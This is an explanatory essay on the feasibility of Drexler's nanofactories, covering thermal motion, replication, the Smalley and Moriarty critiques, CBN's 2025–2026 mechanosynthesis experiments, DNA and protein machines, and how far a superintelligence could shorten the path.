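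A nanofactory could not make everything. Drexler expects it to use mainly common light elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and to make solids such as diamond, graphene and aluminium oxide. These materials are strong because a dense network of bonds holds their atoms together, and they would be stronger without the flaws that present methods leave in them. A 2015 review by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy lists the performance claimed in *Nanosystems*, including parts that withstand a pull of 50 gigapascals, about 25 times as much as very strong steel, and computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt.

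### How much the parts would wobble

Heat makes every part of a machine vibrate. These vibrations are too small to matter in a car engine, but a nanomachine that wobbled by the width of an atom would put atoms in the wrong places. Quantum mechanics also makes positions uncertain, but according to AccessScience, a McGraw Hill reference work, thermal vibration is overwhelmingly more important for nanomachine parts at room temperature.

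If the machinery holds a tool in place like a spring, the typical error in the tool's position is

σ = √(k_B T ÷ k_s)

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature k_B T is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The stiffness k_s is the force needed per unit of distance to push the tool aside, in newtons per metre. A holder with a stiffness of 10 N/m lets the tool wobble by about 0.02 nanometres, and a soft one of 0.1 N/m by about 0.2 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so a tool in the soft holder would often be nearer to the wrong atom.

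The next table gives the chance that, at any moment, the tool is off target along one direction by at least half a bond length, or by at least a whole bond length.

| Stiffness | Typical wobble | Off by half a bond length | Off by a whole bond length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 0.20 nm | 71% | 45% |
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 23% | 1.7% |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 27 trillion |
| 100 N/m | 0.006 nm | Practically never | Practically never |

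Whether 10 N/m is enough depends on how close the nearest wrong site is. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, says the energy needed to reach a wrong position should typically exceed 50 k_B T. That requires a stiffness of about 17 N/m if the wrong site is one bond length away, and about 70 N/m if it is half that distance away.

Arms this stiff look possible in theory. *Nanosystems* proposes a diamond-like arm about 100 nanometres tall and 30 thick. The standard formula for a bending beam gives a solid diamond rod of that size a stiffness of about 125 N/m, though an arm with joints and a hollow core would be less stiff. A rod half as thick bends 16 times as easily, which is why the arms Drexler proposes are stubby.

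The tool at the end of the arm is harder to stiffen, because its tip can be only a few atoms wide. Drexler estimated that one early design, a long, thin tool for pulling hydrogen atoms off a surface, had a sideways stiffness of only about 6 N/m. Even a perfectly rigid arm could not have steadied it. He proposed a version with a braced base that would reach about 65 N/m. Cooling also helps, but the wobble falls only with the square root of the absolute temperature, so at the temperature of liquid helium it would still be about an eighth as large as at room temperature.

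Thermal motion therefore does not rule out machines made of stiff solids. It is a much more serious problem for machines made of protein or DNA, which are far softer.

### Why small machines would be fast

A part that moves back and forth at speed v over a distance L makes about v ÷ L strokes a second, so shorter parts can cycle faster at the same speed. If a robot arm with a reach of a metre makes one stroke a second, an arm a millionth as long could make a million. The load each arm moves shrinks in proportion to the arm's mass, so a kilogram of small arms could process about a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of large ones.

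Drexler gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how fast a nanofactory could work, based on conveyor belts. If molecules sit one nanometre apart on a belt moving at 10 centimetres a second, 100 million of them pass each second. He divided this by 100 to allow for the rest of the factory's machinery. Even then, a nanofactory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, provided it had enough energy and cooling.

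The devices are so small that a factory would need vast numbers of them. At a million atoms a second, one device would take about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. Building a kilogram in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices. Drexler (2015) said in a talk at a US Department of Energy workshop that about 10¹⁵ devices 100 nanometres across would weigh one gram. At that size, the factory's devices would weigh about 14 grams in total, but the conveyors, motors and larger arms around them would weigh much more.

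### Self-replication

No existing factory could make 10¹⁶ nanoscale arms. Drexler's answer is self-replication, a machine's ability to build working copies of itself. Suppose somebody built one machine with a mass of a femtogram (10⁻¹⁵ grams), and it and all its descendants kept copying themselves. Their total mass would reach about a gram after 50 doublings and about a kilogram after 60, since a kilogram is 10¹⁸ femtograms and 2⁶⁰ is slightly more than 10¹⁸. Sixty doublings would take two and a half days if each took an hour, or two months if each took a day.

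This arithmetic assumes that the machine can make all its own parts, that supplies of feedstock and energy keep up with the growth, and that nearly all the copies work. If the machine cannot make one essential part, the doubling stops when people stop supplying that part.

*Engines of Creation* popularised one kind of replicator, the free-living assembler, which would work a little like a bacterium. Drexler sketched a minimal version in *Nanosystems*. Freitas and Merkle describe it as around 100 nanometres across, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which works out at a mass of roughly 0.4 femtograms. It would float in a liquid and carry everything it needed to build another assembler.

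In a nanofactory, by contrast, the devices would stay fixed in place and each would do one job, so none could copy itself alone. The whole factory could still make the parts for a second factory. Drexler preferred this arrangement by 2003, when he told Baum's readers that nanofactories contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A factory would receive purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside, so its designers would not have to make it survive in soil or seawater. Drexler argues that accidental runaway replication is therefore a problem only for other designs.

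Phoenix (2003), of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American advocacy group, designed a simple nanofactory made of many small fabricators. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, present-day engineers could design nearly all of it except the machinery that makes components by mechanosynthesis. Most of the scientific dispute is about that machinery.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering carbon molecules shaped like footballs. He had become interested in nanotechnology through *Engines of Creation*, but in a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he argued that Drexler's assemblers could never work.

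A chemical reaction usually involves several atoms, each of which affects the others. Smalley reasoned that to control the reaction, an assembler would need a separate "finger" to hold each atom. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a whole molecule by a handle, and the molecule's bonds would keep most of its atoms in place. Stickiness is a problem for some reactions, but designers can choose others in which the fragment bonds more strongly to the object than to the tool. Drexler and several colleagues also pointed to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins. It joins molecules in a chosen order without fingers, so Smalley's two problems cannot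 apply to every assembler.

Smalley then changed his objection. In the exchange that Baum introduced, he accepted that something like a ribosome or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water could make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that nanofactories would use no enzymes. Conveyors would carry molecules, as water does in a cell, and chemical groups fixed around the reaction site would reproduce water's other useful effects. Industry already grows diamond and silicon from gases, without enzymes or water.

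Smalley's last and best argument was that two molecules must approach each other along a particular path, with many atoms shifting together, to react as intended, and an arm can push in only a few directions. He wrote that some reaction would usually follow, but mostly the wrong one. Drexler had said that if a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley replied that he had never seen evidence that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

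Neither man could settle by argument how long the list is, but experiments have shown that it is not empty. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple reaction that joined two molecules. This is good evidence that no general principle rules out mechanical chemistry. But a nanofactory would need a set of reactions that together could build all its own parts, and we can infer little about whether such a set exists from one success on a cold metal surface.

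### What ribosomes prove

A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order that the strand specifies. Given different RNA, the same ribosome builds a different protein, usually with every atom bonded in the right place. Ribosomes do this at body temperature, amid constant thermal motion, and they help to build the parts of new ribosomes. A bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes. Physics therefore allows both programmable molecular assembly and self-replication, as Drexler argued using the example of ribosomes.

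Ribosomes are weaker evidence for diamond-like machines. A ribosome makes a chain using essentially one kind of reaction, and the chain then folds up by itself. Building a solid block of diamond takes several kinds of reaction, at sites closely surrounded by similar sites, with fragments that would destroy a protein. Ribosomes also rely on water and random motion to bring them amino acids.

Their performance falls well short of what Drexler proposes. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in several thousand wrong. *Nanosystems* assumes a million operations a second and, in mature systems, one error in 10¹⁵. Organisms may never have needed such speed or accuracy, and machinery that works in a vacuum could not have evolved. The absence of such machines from living things therefore does not show that they are impossible, though this is not evidence that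 they would work.

### Jones on surfaces and thermal motion

The British physicist Richard Jones has made a more careful criticism than Smalley's. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post from around 2005 on his blog Soft Machines, Jones calls *Nanosystems* a carefully written book with no obvious errors and says its proposals do not obviously break physical laws. But he doubts whether anyone could make the machines work. Drexler's designs look like ordinary machinery on a smaller scale, and Jones thinks advocates seriously underestimate how differently matter behaves at that scale.

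One difference is the strength of surface forces. A small object has a lot of surface for its volume, so attractions too weak to notice between two steel gears can make two nanoscale gears stick together. The other difference is Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules around them. Jones expects both to cause more trouble in machines that work in ordinary air or water than in those that work in a cold vacuum.

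Drexler's designs deal with much of this by keeping the machinery sealed and dry. Stiff parts would resist the remaining thermal motion, and designers would choose surfaces that neither react nor lock together. This is a good reply for machinery inside a factory, but it helps less with Freitas's medical machines, whose sensors and limbs would have to touch blood and cells.

The physicist Philip Moriarty, who moves single atoms in his laboratory, raised a related problem in the comments on Jones's post. Atoms at the surface of a solid lack neighbours on one side, and their spare bonds often make them rearrange. A half-built part might therefore change its structure before the next atom arrived. A coating of hydrogen keeps a diamond surface stable, but Moriarty says that few other materials behave so well, and he expects similar problems in every system proposed for mechanosynthesis. When Phoenix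 replied that the choice of chemistry hardly matters for many uses, Moriarty objected that the whole technology depends on individual reactions that nobody had examined closely enough. He added that no experiment had yet demonstrated any of the reactions in *Nanosystems*.

Moriarty's objection is serious because it is specific and cannot be answered with a longer calculation about arms and conveyors. It suggests that the first nanofactories, if anyone builds them, might work with only one or two materials, but it does not show that mechanosynthesis is impossible.

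### Friction and heat

Parts a million times smaller have about a million times as much surface per kilogram to rub together. If nanoscale surfaces rubbed like ordinary metal, a nanofactory would quickly destroy itself.

Drexler's solution is to make the surfaces perfectly regular but mismatched. When the bumps on one surface do not line up with the hollows in the other, some atoms climb while others descend, and the forces nearly cancel. Physicists call this superlubricity and have measured it between layers of graphite. Some drag remains, because moving parts set off vibrations in the material. This drag grows with speed, so slower parts waste less energy on each stroke.

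The chemistry would produce heat too. Suppose the factory wasted one electronvolt for every atom it placed, a little over a quarter of the energy needed to break a typical carbon bond. Building a kilogram of diamond in an hour would give off about 2.2 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. A one-tonne factory that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would give off about 8 megawatts. Drexler calculated that a network of branching coolant channels could carry 100 kilowatts out of each cubic centimetre, so the heat could probably leave the machine. But the factories would still need a power supply and somewhere to put the heat, so their number could not keep doubling every 1,000 seconds for long.

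Smalley imagined assemblers that place a billion atoms a second. Drexler and his colleagues replied that *Nanosystems* assumes only a million, and that diamond-like machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. A nanofactory's speed would depend on cooling as well as on how quickly its arms could move.

### Errors and damage

Small errors add up in a large product. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that the US Congress requested, makes this point about self-assembly, in which molecules fit themselves together without outside guidance. Even if each joining step is very reliable, the chance of a fault rises with the number of parts, and beyond a certain complexity almost every product has one.

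The accuracy a machine needs therefore depends on its size. Drexler's minimal assembler has about 20 million atoms. If it took one operation to place each atom, and one operation in 10⁸ failed, about four copies in five would be perfect. A cubic micrometre of diamond, the largest block that the mills would make, contains about 180 billion atoms:

| Chance of error per operation | Result for a one-micrometre block |
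|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁸ | About 1,800 errors in every block |
| 1 in 10¹² | About one block in six has an error |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | About one block in 5,700 has an error |

The Council notes that manufacturers and living things both deal with the problem by sorting and correcting as they go. A nanofactory could test each block and discard the faulty ones, so that errors would not pass from one stage to the next. This could work well at an error rate of one in 10¹², but not at one in 10⁸, because there would be no good blocks to keep. Many products would also tolerate some misplaced atoms, and a chair with a billion of them would be as good as a perfect one.

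Even perfectly built machines would break down over time. Freitas's 1999 book *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that background radiation would disable several per cent of well-designed machines a cubic micrometre in size each year. A one-kilogram factory might contain 100 trillion units of about this size. If 3 per cent failed each year, the factory would lose about 95,000 every second. It would need spare units throughout and a way to bypass broken ones, much as computer memory works around bad cells. Drexler and Phoenix both include such redundancy in their designs. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, so this objection is less troubling than Moriarty's.

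### The missing route from today's tools

A nanofactory could build other nanofactories, but nobody has built the first one. The National Research Council observes that people might readily make three-dimensional structures of this kind, but only with "tools that do not yet exist". A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. Advocates have proposed two main routes to a first nanofactory.

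Drexler favours starting with soft materials. Biologists can already make proteins and strands of DNA that fold into chosen shapes, and he would use these to build a tiny 3D printer that works in liquid. Pulses of light would drive its motors in steps of about a nanometre. The printing head would uncover a chosen site on a surface, where building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach by themselves. The printer would be too soft to place small molecules accurately, but it could build slightly stiffer machines, which could build stiffer ones still. Conveyors would gradually replace the liquid as the way to deliver building blocks, and the last machines would work dry.

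Jones doubts that soft machines could lead to hard ones in this way. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he had not written much about the stage Jones questions, the change from liquid to dry operation. Drexler suggests introducing mechanical transport while the machines are still in liquid, then gradually reducing the liquid. This general plan is sensible, but it lacks a specific series of machines in which each could build the next.

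The direct route skips the soft machines. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) proposes a small set of tools for building diamond with a scanning probe microscope in a very high vacuum. Ordinary equipment would make the simplest tools, which would then make the others. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that he was more enthusiastic about hard approaches like this than about soft ones, although he had criticised the details of an earlier proposal by Freitas. The drawback is speed, because a microscope moves one tip slowly and a factory needs a huge number of them.

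How much a superintelligence could help depends on the route. Soft machines are hard to design, because tiny differences in energy determine how a protein folds, but laboratories can make them quite easily once they have a design. Drexler chose stiff machines for *Nanosystems* partly because computers can model them reliably, but he concedes that they will be among the hardest things to make. A superintelligence might therefore finish the plans for a nanofactory long before it had the tools to build one. It could probably speed up the soft route more, by designing thousands of molecules at once for laboratories to test, but each generation of machines would have to work before it could build the next.

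There may also be less reason to follow either route to the end. The science writer Philip Ball, reviewing *Nanosystems* for *Nature* in 1993, suggested that chemists might reach some of Drexler's goals more directly. Jones thinks the most important uses of nanotechnology will be in computing, energy and medicine, where the strength of diamond hardly matters and softer machines could be useful much sooner.

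### What the official reviews concluded

Drexler ended his part of the 2003 exchange by asking for an independent scientific review. Congress ordered one the same week in a law on nanotechnology research, but asked only whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. The National Research Council's committee found it feasible for materials and simple devices, and also chose to consider Drexler's larger proposal.

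The committee found no specific mistake in Drexler's calculations and accepted that they used established science, but it found them difficult to judge because so few experiments had tested the main ideas. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems. It compared his work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian who published the theory of space rockets in 1903, more than half a century before anyone reached orbit. The comparison is generous, but the committee also applied it to space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

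Drexler later wrote that conservative engineering analysis shows his factories could work, and mentioned that the National Academy of Sciences, the Council's parent body, had reviewed the analysis. The review did not endorse his conclusion.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy gives this conclusion little weight because only two pages of the Society's report discuss the subject. Those pages cite little beyond the exchange with Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. They also seem to concern free-living assemblers more than factories.

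Open Philanthropy's 2015 review found no scientific consensus on whether the technology is possible even in principle, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. The review relied on interviews with five people (Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone, an Open Philanthropy adviser) and did not examine the technical arguments closely. The interviewees generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle. This is only modest support, because two of the five were leading advocates, and "some form" could mean much less than a desktop factory that makes computers and copies of itself. Moriarty, for example, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials.

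The five disagreed about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. But Drexler did not predict nanofactories by 2025, because nobody was then organising the kind of focused engineering project he had in mind. Jones estimated that significantly enlarging the field would cost about $150 million over ten years, less than a tenth of what the US government's nanotechnology programme was due to receive in 2015 alone.

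## What has been built so far at the scale of atoms

As of December 2026, nobody has built a nanofactory, but CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has carried out a few of the reactions one would need. It presses single molecules against a silicon surface and pulls them away, either leaving carbon atoms in chosen places or removing chosen silicon atoms. Other laboratories have made moving parts from designed proteins and folded DNA, which are softer but much easier to produce in large numbers.

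CBN's work follows an earlier attempt that stalled. In the 2000s Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that hoped to see nanofactories on the market by 2030. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reports in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots deadly threat or dead end* (2023) that nearly all its members were theorists. The one experimental team, under Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months because the atoms of a diamond surface are extremely hard to image. Without an image, nobody could tell whether a reaction had worked.

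CBN works on silicon, whose surface is much easier to image. Its money comes from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, which bought a firm named Nanofactory Corporation in 2017, as the chemist Damian Allis recounts in an announcement of the book *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Allis, Freitas and Merkle are among the several dozen co-authors of CBN's papers. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, Freitas and Merkle also contributed ideas to the three main papers.

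### A microscope with its parts exchanged

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface. A voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current depends so steeply on distance that it reveals the height of single atoms. Physicists have used such tips to push atoms around since about 1990. But they rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, so reactions involving those atoms are hard to repeat.

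Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got round this by making the probe flat and the surface spiky. Their probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. They heat it to 1,200 °C until its top becomes a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. Tall, widely spaced molecules stand on the surface below. Each molecule is far narrower than the probe, so it acts as a sharp tip, and the resulting image shows the probe.

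The team builds on the flat probe, using the molecules as both tips and tools. Each molecule's body is a rigid cage of atoms with a germanium atom at the top, and three legs attach the molecule to the surface. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, under a protective cap of iodine. The team changes tools by moving the probe over another molecule.

The first reaction they tried was removing one hydrogen atom from a silicon probe covered in hydrogen:

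1. A higher voltage knocks the iodine off a molecule and exposes the reactive carbon pair.
2. The team lines the pair up with the chosen hydrogen atom and sets the voltage to zero.
3. It moves the probe 0.2 nanometres closer, pulls it back and takes a new picture. If nothing has changed, it tries again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.
4. Once the picture changes, it images the same spot with a fresh molecule to check the result.

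This removed the right atom in 27 of 28 trials, at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero. The voltage was zero, so no current drove the reaction. The team calculated that an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts (eV) keeps the hydrogen in place when the carbon is too far away, and that the barrier disappears as the two come together. Drexler had analysed a similar hydrogen-removing tool for diamond in *Nanosystems*, so the result weakens Moriarty's complaint that nobody had demonstrated any of the book's reactions.

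### Placing carbon

Adding atoms took a little longer. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first removed two hydrogen atoms from the probe, leaving a reactive silicon atom on each side of a shallow trough. They pressed a tool against this spot, and its outer carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the tool away, its carbon-germanium bond broke. The two carbon atoms stayed behind and settled across the trough, one attached to each side.

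They could then press a second tool against the pair and lengthen it into a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. The next table gives the success rate for each step in building two such chains side by side.

| Step | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
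| Lengthen the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Each rate counts only attempts that started from a correct earlier structure. The chance of completing all four steps without a mistake is the product of the rates, about 70 per cent. In the most common mistake with a known cause, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom, which happened in nine of the 351 attempts.

The largest figure was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Patterns lasted for days to weeks in the cold microscope. But the pairs in the X are bonded to the silicon and not to one another, so the X is more like a drawing than a solid object. The microscope does not identify elements directly, so the team infers what it has made by comparing its pictures with simulated ones and by watching how each tool's imaging changes after a reaction.

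These results answer part of Smalley's objection that an atom might never come off the "finger" that held it, because with the right chemistry it comes off more than nine times in ten.

### Removing silicon

The same germanium tool was much less predictable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Because the outcomes were so mixed, the researchers could rarely aim for a pattern of more than about five steps.

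They then made a tool with a carbon atom in place of the germanium. The new tool holds its carbon pair more tightly, so a different bond has to break when the probe pulls back. It removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to remove about ten atoms one after another, leaving an L-shaped hole.

Blue and colleagues credit this improvement to the exchange of a single atom. That probably explains most of it, but they also shortened the tool's legs to reduce the number of ways it could stand on the surface. A perfect score in 100 attempts is still consistent with a true failure rate of 3 or 4 per cent, and the score counts only whether silicon came out. Sometimes a pull loosened a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface until the team removed it with another tool. They describe this removal as a preliminary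 form of error correction.

The May and June results suggest that success depends on the surface as well as the tool. The germanium tool succeeded 93 per cent of the time when the team had prepared two reactive sites in a surface otherwise covered with hydrogen, and 54 per cent of the time on bare silicon. A nanofactory would need both a reliable way to prepare every site and a tool to fill it.

CBN is also working on smaller building blocks. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes tools that offer one carbon atom with two hydrogens attached, almost the smallest possible piece for building carbon structures.

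Allis considers the debate over feasibility resolved. That is fair for the claim that a machine can make strong bonds at chosen sites by moving molecules into place, but not for the claim that nanofactories would work. Each CBN tool works once, and nobody has shown how to reload it. Nobody has used such tools to build a solid block or a part of another tool either.

### From 18 atoms to a speck of diamond

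If each step of a build works with probability p, then n steps in a row all work with probability pⁿ. At 93 per cent per step, a ten-step build succeeds about half the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 1 in 1,400 | Practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A cube of diamond 100 nanometres across, about the size of a coronavirus, contains roughly 176 million atoms. Placing them two at a time would take 88 million steps. About one step in 15 fails at present, and a 50% chance of a perfect cube would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 127 million.

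Far fewer mistakes would remain if the builder could restore the site after each failure and try again. At a 93 per cent success rate, seven failures in a row would happen only about once in 120 million placements, which is almost good enough for the cube. CBN already checks each step with a new picture, but it lacks a tool for removing misplaced carbon, which is much harder than picking off a loose silicon atom.

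Speed is the bigger difficulty. At one placement a minute, the cube would take about 167 years. That pace is probably optimistic, because the team has to find a fresh tool, remove its iodine, line it up and take several pictures. At the million operations a second that Drexler assumes, the same cube would take a minute and a half.

Adding microscopes would not finish the first cube any sooner, because a thousand probes cannot reach the same spot at once. The probes would have to make separate blocks for another machine to join. In the nanofactory design, larger arms join the blocks, but nobody has tried this with blocks built by mechanosynthesis.

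In a Hacker News thread about the May paper (gene-h, 2026), a commenter using the name of Jeremy Barton, one of CBN's co-authors, wrote that the basic scientific question was settled and the next one was scale: "We need LOTS of manipulators." The commenter suggested that precise tools might build copies of themselves, or that engineers might first make cruder manipulators out of proteins, DNA and electronics.

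### Proteins and DNA

In 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed starting with proteins. Bacteria can make almost any protein if given the right gene, so anyone who could work out which chain of amino acids folds into which shape could use bacteria to make machine parts by the billion. For decades very few people could work this out, and only for simple shapes.

AI has largely removed that obstacle. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Other models work in the opposite direction. A diffusion model starts with randomly placed pieces of a protein and shifts them step by step into a plausible shape, and a second model chooses amino acids that should fold into it. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington tested proteins it had designed this way to stick to particular targets. About 19 per cent worked, roughly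 a hundred times the earlier success rate.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler concludes that AI has reopened the path he described in 1981. By "generative" he means technologies that can make a wide range of other things. He is right about the design of shapes, but designers have made less progress on controlled movement, which a machine also needs. In 2022 Baker's group reported protein rings that assembled around protein axles. The rings could sit at several angles, but nothing drove them to turn in one direction. Drexler writes that the chain of developments from proteins to factories "remains long" and would involve several more generations of materials and devices.

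DNA is easier to design than protein because its folding follows simple pairing rules. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, researchers mix a long strand of about 7,000 units with about 200 short strands. Each short strand sticks to two or more distant places on the long one and pulls them together, folding the long strand into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres wide.

Laboratories have since made working devices from DNA. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group in New York built a miniature assembly line, in which a DNA walker moved past three stations and picked up a gold particle from each one the researchers had switched on. In 2018 a group in Munich made a 25-nanometre arm that electric fields could swing in milliseconds. Titotal, who considers DNA nanotechnology the most promising branch of the field, also mentions a DNA robot that targeted tumours in mice.

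These devices have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to CBN's. Hundreds of billions of identical DNA structures can fold at once in a drop of liquid, but they are soft and wobble. In 2016 Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz used a DNA hinge to adjust the average distance between two molecules in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. But thermal motion kept shifting the molecules by about 0.5 nanometres either way, more than three times the length of a carbon bond. Such a hinge could bring together molecules that react in only one way, but it was not precise enough to target one atom rather than its neighbour on a diamond surface.

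Since then, researchers have mostly made DNA structures larger and easier to produce. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a digest of research in the field, lists new design rules from the University of Texas for faster folding with fewer failures, and a method for designing structures a micrometre or more across. Making the structures larger does not make them stiff enough for mechanosynthesis, though, and titotal asks why anyone would prefer to mount a tool on a wobbly biological arm when a microscope can already hold it steady. The best answer is that DNA arms could be made by the billion, and nobody can afford that many microscopes.

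### What a superintelligence could shorten

AI has transformed protein design but helped mechanosynthesis much less. As the commenter on Hacker News observed, mechanosynthesis got started without it. One likely reason for the difference is that AI has had far less data on mechanosynthesis to learn from. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures determined by experiment, while CBN's three main papers report the outcomes of about 740 attempted reactions in total, with two kinds of tool.

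Automation could change that. A mechanosynthesis step takes minutes, and software already controls most of the equipment. If a hundred automated microscopes each tried one reaction every ten minutes, they would pass CBN's published total in about 75 minutes. An AI could then learn which tools, sites and movements work. There are many movements left to try, because CBN has mostly moved its tools straight in and out, and a sideways or tilted pull might break a different bond.

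AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI that manipulates individual molecules. In August the Russian site iXBT described a "nanofabricator" intended to let AI assemble matter one atom at a time. The eventual aim is autonomous "materials factories". CBN seems to have published no new mechanosynthesis results since June. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

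More intelligence should also speed up the choice of tools. A chemist can vary a tool's legs, its cage and the fragment it carries, which gives thousands of combinations. Making each new tool takes a chain of chemical reactions. A superintelligence could reject most candidates before anyone made them, if its predictions were accurate enough.

### How far simulation can replace experiments

In principle, the equations of quantum mechanics predict every chemical reaction, but computers can solve them exactly only for tiny systems, because every electron affects every other. To describe N electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction, a computer would have to store about 10³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, which would require about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A CBN tool without its iodine has 185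 electrons, which would require about 10⁵⁵⁵.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, treats the electrons as a cloud of varying density. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. The computing time of a more accurate method, which many chemists use as a standard, grows with the seventh power. With that method, making the system ten times larger would turn an hour's calculation into one of more than a thousand years, although some shortcuts reduce the time by giving up some accuracy.

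The outcome of a reaction can depend on very small differences in energy. When CBN's germanium tool pulls away from silicon, either the carbon's bond to the germanium or its new bond to the silicon can break. Blue and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.213 eV for the germanium bond and 5.184 eV for the silicon bond. The gap of 0.03 eV is smaller than the error that chemists accept in a very good calculation. Taken literally, these figures mean that the silicon bond should break first and the tool should keep its carbon, but on a prepared surface the tool nearly always releases it. A fuller simulation of the tool's movement did predict the right result.

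Titotal found a similar uncertainty in the older work on diamond. In one simulation by Freitas's group, a germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, while in a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time. Titotal doubted the later result, and a reader replied that the first simulation might have left out the energy of the atoms' vibrations. Only an experiment could settle the question, and nobody has done one on diamond.

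But engineers do not need exact answers if they can avoid reactions whose possible outcomes are closely matched. Swapping germanium for carbon strengthened the critical bond by about 0.28 eV, nearly ten times the gap that had been too small to trust, and the results went from mixed to uniform. A superintelligence could look for reactions that favour the right outcome by a wide margin, and ignore the rest. This would shorten Smalley's list of usable reactions, perhaps by a lot, but the remaining ones would be much easier to predict.

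Better approximations would lengthen the list again. In 2025 Microsoft researchers improved density functional theory with a neural network trained on highly accurate calculations for small molecules, reducing typical errors for such molecules to about 0.04 eV. Drexler's claim that computers can model nanoscale machinery reliably is reasonable for gears and conveyors, where no bonds are supposed to break, but not for the chemistry at the tip of a tool.

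In a 2023 post, Titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the pace of research then, if they ever came. Titotal expected AI to help with coding and some of the experimental work, but thought that ordering parts, preparing samples and working out what went wrong would still slow progress. Some of this pessimism now looks excessive. Titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and within three years CBN had done it hundreds of times, though on silicon. Readers also objected that Titotal mostly considered the pace of human research and assumed no intelligence explosion, so the post is limited evidence about a superintelligence.

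Most of the practical delays are short. Preparing a silicon surface takes hours, and robots could do much of it. Building large numbers of manipulators would probably take longest. For one of its tests, CBN etched an array of small silicon points four micrometres apart. A square centimetre of such an array would hold about six million points, and chipmakers could produce them cheaply. But each point would need its own motor, able to position it to within a few hundredths of a nanometre without shaking its neighbours, and nobody yet knows how to make six million such motors.

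## How software could be made free of faults

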